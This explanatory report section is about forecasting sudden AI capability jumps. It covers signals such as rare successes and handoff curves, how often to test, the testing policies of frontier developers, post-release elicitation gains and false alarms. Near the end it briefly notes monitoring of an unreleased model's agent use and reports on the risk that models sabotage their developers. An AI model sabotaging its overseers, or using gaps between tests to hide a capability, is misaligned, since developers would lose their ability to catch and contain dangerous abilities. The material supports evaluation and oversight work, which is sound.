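Rare successes in the training logs explain the difference. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, which could be as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts. At that rate, the test of 150 problems, with 9,600 attempts in total, had about a 64% chance of finding no successes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would have required about 64,000 attempts. A model can therefore score zero on an ordinary test and still succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to build on those successes.

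Primitive coverage was a weaker predictor. The models in the third row had seen the second operation only within combinations and almost always failed to perform it alone. A forecast based on separate skills would have put them in the acquisition-limited regime, yet all three improved considerably. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring coverage improves predictions based on full-solution support.

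*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship on more natural tasks. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. For the checkpoint saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from about 2% to 18%. Checkpoints that could solve more problems within a given number of attempts before reinforcement learning could generally solve more after it.

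This suggests a direct way to forecast a jump, which is to apply the later stage of training to an early checkpoint and measure the result. One trial may not be enough, because reinforcement learning failed with some random seeds for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens. The results above come only from runs that worked. The training data also matters. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the benefit of reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times as large.

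### Fine-tuning weaker models

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. In 2024, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to predict when larger models would start to succeed at a task without such training. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune weak models on different amounts of task data. With more data, weaker models start to succeed.
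2. For each amount of data D, estimate the turning point E, the level of prediction error at which performance starts to rise. (Prediction error here means error on general text, which falls as models become more capable.) Fit the curve E = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
3. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that would normally appear in a prompt. The value of E there is the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

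The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, the method worked with models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed for ordinary success. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half. If a developer's training runs used four times as much computing power each year, the method would give about a year's notice on MMLU and GSM8K and about six months' notice on the other tests.

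Snell and colleagues also applied the method to a hard programming test on which LLaMA 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that similar models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no such model existed. They didn't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a new mechanism or brings out an ability already there.

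*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that doesn't need fine-tuning. The method gives a model an expert's solution and measures how well the model predicts each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step, so this score can improve while the success rate stays at zero.

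They tested the method on OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. Using checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from prediction error and 5.5 for forecasts from the amount of training. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, but it avoided most of the large errors.

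This is a much longer range than fine-tuning achieved, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Patel and colleagues forecast later checkpoints of the same model, not larger models, and did not focus on abilities that appear suddenly. They also used harder reasoning tests, but on those they extrapolated only the new score, not accuracy.

Small-scale experiments can also mislead forecasters if the models are badly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 to 34 million parameters to forecast the prediction error of larger models. They saw no clear trend when they tried four or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. With 64 combinations the trend was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to their settings, so a failed trial may be weak evidence about how a larger model would perform.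 Even good forecasts of prediction error may not help predict particular abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks follow a reliable trend.

### When nobody knows the parts

Howe's method requires a named ability with a known precursor, which most abilities that worry AI developers don't have. Leading developers usually train each large model only once, with no matching runs in which the ability can't appear, so they can't measure false alarms as Howe did. Howe suggests building a collection of such runs by removing the training data an ability needs.

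One response is to look for warning signs that don't depend on a known circuit. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) looks for them in how the training error changes as the weights move in different directions. Xu extended this search from modular arithmetic to SCAN, a test in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

General signals of this kind need thorough testing. One of Howe's signals seemed to warn of grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it failed when Howe tested it on new runs. It gave false alarms and had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training rather than approaching grokking. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method also doesn't require naming a skill, but it detects an improvement only after the improvement has begun.

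If the task is known but the abstraction isn't, forecasters can measure search directly by the average number of attempts per success. This number should fall when a model finds a useful abstraction, whatever the abstraction is. It is difficult to measure on hard tasks, which may need millions of attempts before the first success.

Qu describes a test that could help, in which researchers supply the first part of a correct solution and let the model finish it. In the earlier 20-step example, a model whose chance of getting each step right rose from 50% to 60% would probably still fail every one of 1,000 attempts. If the researchers supply the first ten steps, the same improvement raises the expected number of successes from about one to about six.

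This test could miss an abstraction that replaces the whole approach, because the supplied steps commit the model to the old one. Patel and colleagues' score has a similar weakness, because a model that had found a better method might predict the expert's next step less well.

Researchers can't choose a task to sample or supply a solution for an ability nobody has thought of. But an abstraction powerful enough to change the pace of progress would have to help with many tasks, and a large and varied test set would probably include some of them. If the number of attempts per success fell on several unrelated tasks at once, the model might have learned a new abstraction that helps with all of them, even if nobody could identify it. More computing power or better training data could produce the same pattern, so researchers would need to compare checkpoints from a single run and check what data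 the model had seen between them. The lead time would be however long the model took to go from rare successes to reliable ones, which could be very short.

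## Warning signs in capability evaluations

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Developers use them to decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon. But a score of zero doesn't show how close the model is to succeeding. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts has a 98% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 attempts.

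Evaluators therefore need signs that can change while the score stays at zero. The seven main candidates are rare complete successes, partial credit, tests of separate skills, success with help, falling search effort, reuse of one method across unrelated tasks, and precursors inside the network.

### Rare successes

The most direct sign is full-solution support, because even a few complete successes give reinforcement learning something to build on.

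A lack of successes is harder to interpret. If n attempts all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the rate could still be almost 0.3%. In Sun and colleagues' programming experiment, each training step included 768 attempts, so a model with that success rate would produce about two successes per step. To be 95% confident that a model's initial success rate would yield less than one expected success in N training attempts, an evaluator needs about 3N failed attempts, which makes the test larger than the training.

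Successes can also mislead, because a model may guess correctly. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64% chance of finding it in 1,024 attempts. Qu recommends checking a random sample of successful attempts for valid reasoning and reporting how many fail the check.

### Partial credit and separate skills

Partial credit can show progress before the first complete success. For example, an evaluator might count the stages of a simulated cyberattack that an agent completes. The count is most useful if every successful attack has to pass through those stages. Otherwise a model can earn credit without getting closer to a solution, as happened when partial credit stalled in the DELTA experiment. Early progress may also be little help in predicting when complete success will come, as with copying in Howe's models.

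Testing skills separately helps to show which ones a model lacks. For the cyberattack, the tests might cover finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and moving to another machine. A model that lacks one of these skills is unlikely to complete the attack unless it finds another route. Even with all of them, it may be unable to combine them. Some models also fail to show a skill in isolation but use it within a full solution.

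When a model solves the whole task but fails the skill tests, Qu suggests reading its successful attempts. If the model took unexpected steps, the evaluators tested the wrong skills. If it took the expected steps, the skill tests need fixing. If its reasoning is invalid, it may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut, and it will probably do worse on new problems.

### Success with help

In Qu's test, a model finishes a partly completed solution. Evaluators can repeat the test with different numbers of steps supplied and graph the results. This graph, which Qu calls a handoff curve, can distinguish models that perform identically when given no steps.

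Suppose models A and B each complete a 20-step task roughly once in 3,000 attempts. Model A gets each step right 67% of the time. Model B gets the fifth step right only once in 1,000 tries, but gets each of the other 19 right 95% of the time. If the evaluator supplies the first ten steps, A finishes the task in about 2% of attempts and B in about 60%. Model B would often succeed unaided if it had the idea needed for the fifth step, which it could get from further training, a user or a published paper.

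The help may also supply the hardest part of the task. A model that can finish a proof when given the key lemma may still be far from finding that lemma itself. Varying the help makes the result easier to interpret. Telling the model which operation comes next tests whether it can carry out the operation, while giving it only the current state also tests whether it can choose the operation.

Tools are also a form of help. If a model fails a task without a calculator but succeeds with one, arithmetic was the obstacle. When users can easily add the same tool, the score with the tool is the one that matters for safety.

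### Search effort and shared methods

A fall in the average effort per success can reveal an unknown abstraction, but counting attempts alone can mislead. Suppose one version of a model needs 100 attempts of 1,000 words each to solve a problem, and the next needs two attempts of 50,000 words each. The number of attempts has fallen 50-fold, but the model still writes 100,000 words per success because it now does the searching within each attempt.

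The set of tasks also has to stay the same. Suppose a model needs ten attempts for each easy task and can't solve the hard ones. A better model needs two attempts for each easy task and 50 for each hard one. If there are equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the average number of attempts per solved task rises from 10 to 26, although the second model is better at every task.

Evaluators could look for the same unusual procedure in solutions to unrelated tasks, such as chemistry, scheduling and programming problems. Similar wording is weak evidence that a model is reusing one method, because it may have learned a writing style from its training examples. A better test is to block the method and see whether performance falls on all the tasks. Blocking is easy if the method is a stored function or an external tool. If it is part of a neural network, researchers need access to the weights and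 must first find the part that implements it.

### Precursors and the spacing of tests

An internal precursor may form for another purpose, and even a reliable one is useful only if someone checks for it in time. In Howe's small models, the warning typically came at 0.843 of the time to the event. If an ability appears on day 100 of training, the precursor would then appear on about day 84. Suppose a developer tests the model each time the amount of training doubles. The last test before day 100 could come anywhere from day 50 onwards. If the timing of the tests is otherwise random, the chance that one of them falls between the precursor and the event is

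ln(1/0.843) ÷ ln 2 = 0.171 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 0.25.

The developer would catch the warning about one time in four, and otherwise the ability would appear without warning. If the developer tested only at each fourfold increase, ln 4 would replace ln 2 and the chance of catching the warning would fall to 0.12, or about one in eight.

To catch every warning, the developer would have to test each time training grew by about 19%, which is about 14 tests for each tenfold increase in training. Testing at each doubling would take three or four. Tests at fixed intervals work better late in a run. Weekly tests would catch the warning for any ability that appeared after about day 45.

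Precautions also take time to prepare. If they take ten days, the developer has to test between day 84 and day 90 to be ready by day 100. If the developer tests at each doubling, a test would fall in that window only about 9% of the time.

These figures assume that a rule from very small models learning a single ability carries over to large models and other abilities, which nobody has shown. Even among Howe's 80 runs, the warning came between 74% and 90% of the way to the event. With tests at each doubling, the chance of catching the warning is 44% if it comes at the early end of that range and 16% if it comes at the late end.

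### What leading developers require

Many developers have published policies on when they will test for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine that address how often to test.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company adopted a rule close to the one in the calculation. The rule required a full assessment at each fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after pre-training. Effective compute multiplies computing power by the efficiency of algorithms, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. The current version of the policy sets its schedule mainly by the calendar.

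OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the older document is still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", warning levels set slightly below the dangerous ones.

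| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it assesses models | Every 3–6 months, plus extra analyses of public models that are significantly more capable and, within 30 days, of internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Before releasing any frontier model, and sometimes at a checkpoint during development | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, with lighter checks after further training |
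| Margin below a dangerous threshold | No fixed margin | "Appropriate safety margins", with no number | Alert thresholds, with no number |
| Reassessment after release | When a new model is significantly more capable; new tools are not a separate trigger | After significant new features, access to fine-tuning, release of the weights or unexpectedly large gains | When further training has materially raised capability; tests try to include tools that others are likely to add |

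None of the three now gives a numerical margin. Anthropic's first policy did, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning is weakest for abilities that jump, which are the ones that most need a buffer.

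Google DeepMind addresses the time between tests most explicitly. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model could reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment, and the company may test more often if progress speeds up. But if the score stays at zero until the ability jumps, an alert threshold based only on that score can't give advance warning.

Some thresholds can confirm a change only after it has happened. One of OpenAI's criteria for "Critical", its highest level of AI self-improvement, is that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and that this pace lasts several months. After three months at that pace, the company would already have developed about three new generations. OpenAI calls this criterion a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading indicator, an AI agent that does research better than any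 human.

Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, but found that this schedule led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. One solution is to run automated tests often and reserve expert testing for models that trigger a warning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use versions of this approach. Outsiders have little means of checking how well any of this testing works. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

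### Gains after a model's release

A test result depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. Users may find better methods after the developer has finished testing, which can make the same model more dangerous.

*Compute-equivalent gain* allows such improvements to be compared with a safety margin. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* defines it as how many times more training compute a model would need to match the improvement. In an older estimate, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some techniques are worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the original training cost. A single technique in that range would use up most or all of a sixfold buffer. One at the top of the range would equal more than two of Anthropic's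 former fourfold testing intervals, without any new pre-training.

More recent evidence concerns scaffolds, the software that prompts a model and connects it to tools. According to PulseAugur's *AI model performance heavily depends on prompting method, study finds*, changing only the scaffold altered accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. A model that scored 40% with one scaffold could therefore score 68% with another, crossing a 50% alarm threshold. More capable models were not consistently less sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

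That comparison shows how much a poor scaffold can lower a model's measured ability, but not how much the ability grows after release. Measuring that growth requires testing successive versions of the same base model. METR (2024) did this with agents built on GPT-4, starting with the raw pre-trained model, and left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base.

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and says it will reassess its tests as techniques improve. This is practical for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but much harder once the weights are public. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that the developer would then have to anticipate what the entire machine-learning research community might do with the model. It suggests forecasting improvements in elicitation and continuing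 to test with current techniques. But if a later test reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can't recall copies of the weights.

### False alarms and misses

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on an unconfirmed warning sign. After a few days of testing Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened security, monitored all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standards.

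If the alarm was false, OpenAI's response mainly caused delay and extra security work, but ignoring a true alarm might have left a model capable of serious attacks running without adequate controls. A precaution is worth taking when the expected harm it would prevent outweighs the burden it imposes, so weak evidence can be enough to justify one when the possible harm is very large.

Qu's experiments allow a small-scale comparison of warning rules. Reinforcement learning improved the first-attempt success rate in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and preparation. The table shows how well two signs, measured before reinforcement learning, would have predicted those improvements.

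| Rule for raising an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one complete success | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Every separate skill present | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Either sign | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Complete successes were the better single sign, but using either sign would have caught every improvement. The numbers are small, the tasks were artificial, and some of the models could already do them fairly well.

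One reason to act on separate skills alone is that a complete success may come too late. Gemma, for example, had both skills but no successes on Qu's test before reinforcement learning. But nearly every leading model can already read technical papers, write code and use tools, so an alarm based on such skills would almost always be on.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 models are close to gaining a dangerous ability, and that the basic skills are present in all 5 and in 90 of the other 95. An alarm based on those skills raises the probability that a model is close only from 5% to 5.3%. If a precaution costs 1% as much as the harm it would prevent, it was already worthwhile at 5%, so the developer should take it with every model. If it costs 20% as much, 5.3% is too low to justify it. A more selective sign, present in 4 of the 5 and only 8 of the other 95, would raise the probability to 33% and justify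 the more expensive precaution.

The objection therefore holds for drastic responses, such as stopping a training run, but common skills can still justify precautions that take little effort on every model. Anthropic, for example, has committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it did not want to rely only on its assessments of whether its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it reported that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

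Frequent testing makes false alarms more common. If each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 14 tests have about a 25% chance of producing at least one. A second, more precise test can filter out many of these before the developer takes expensive action. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause its development or deployment, or take other measures such as more precise tests. If training continues during the second test, the model may go from rare successes to reliable ones before the result arrives. A short pause in training prevents this but leaves expensive hardware idle.
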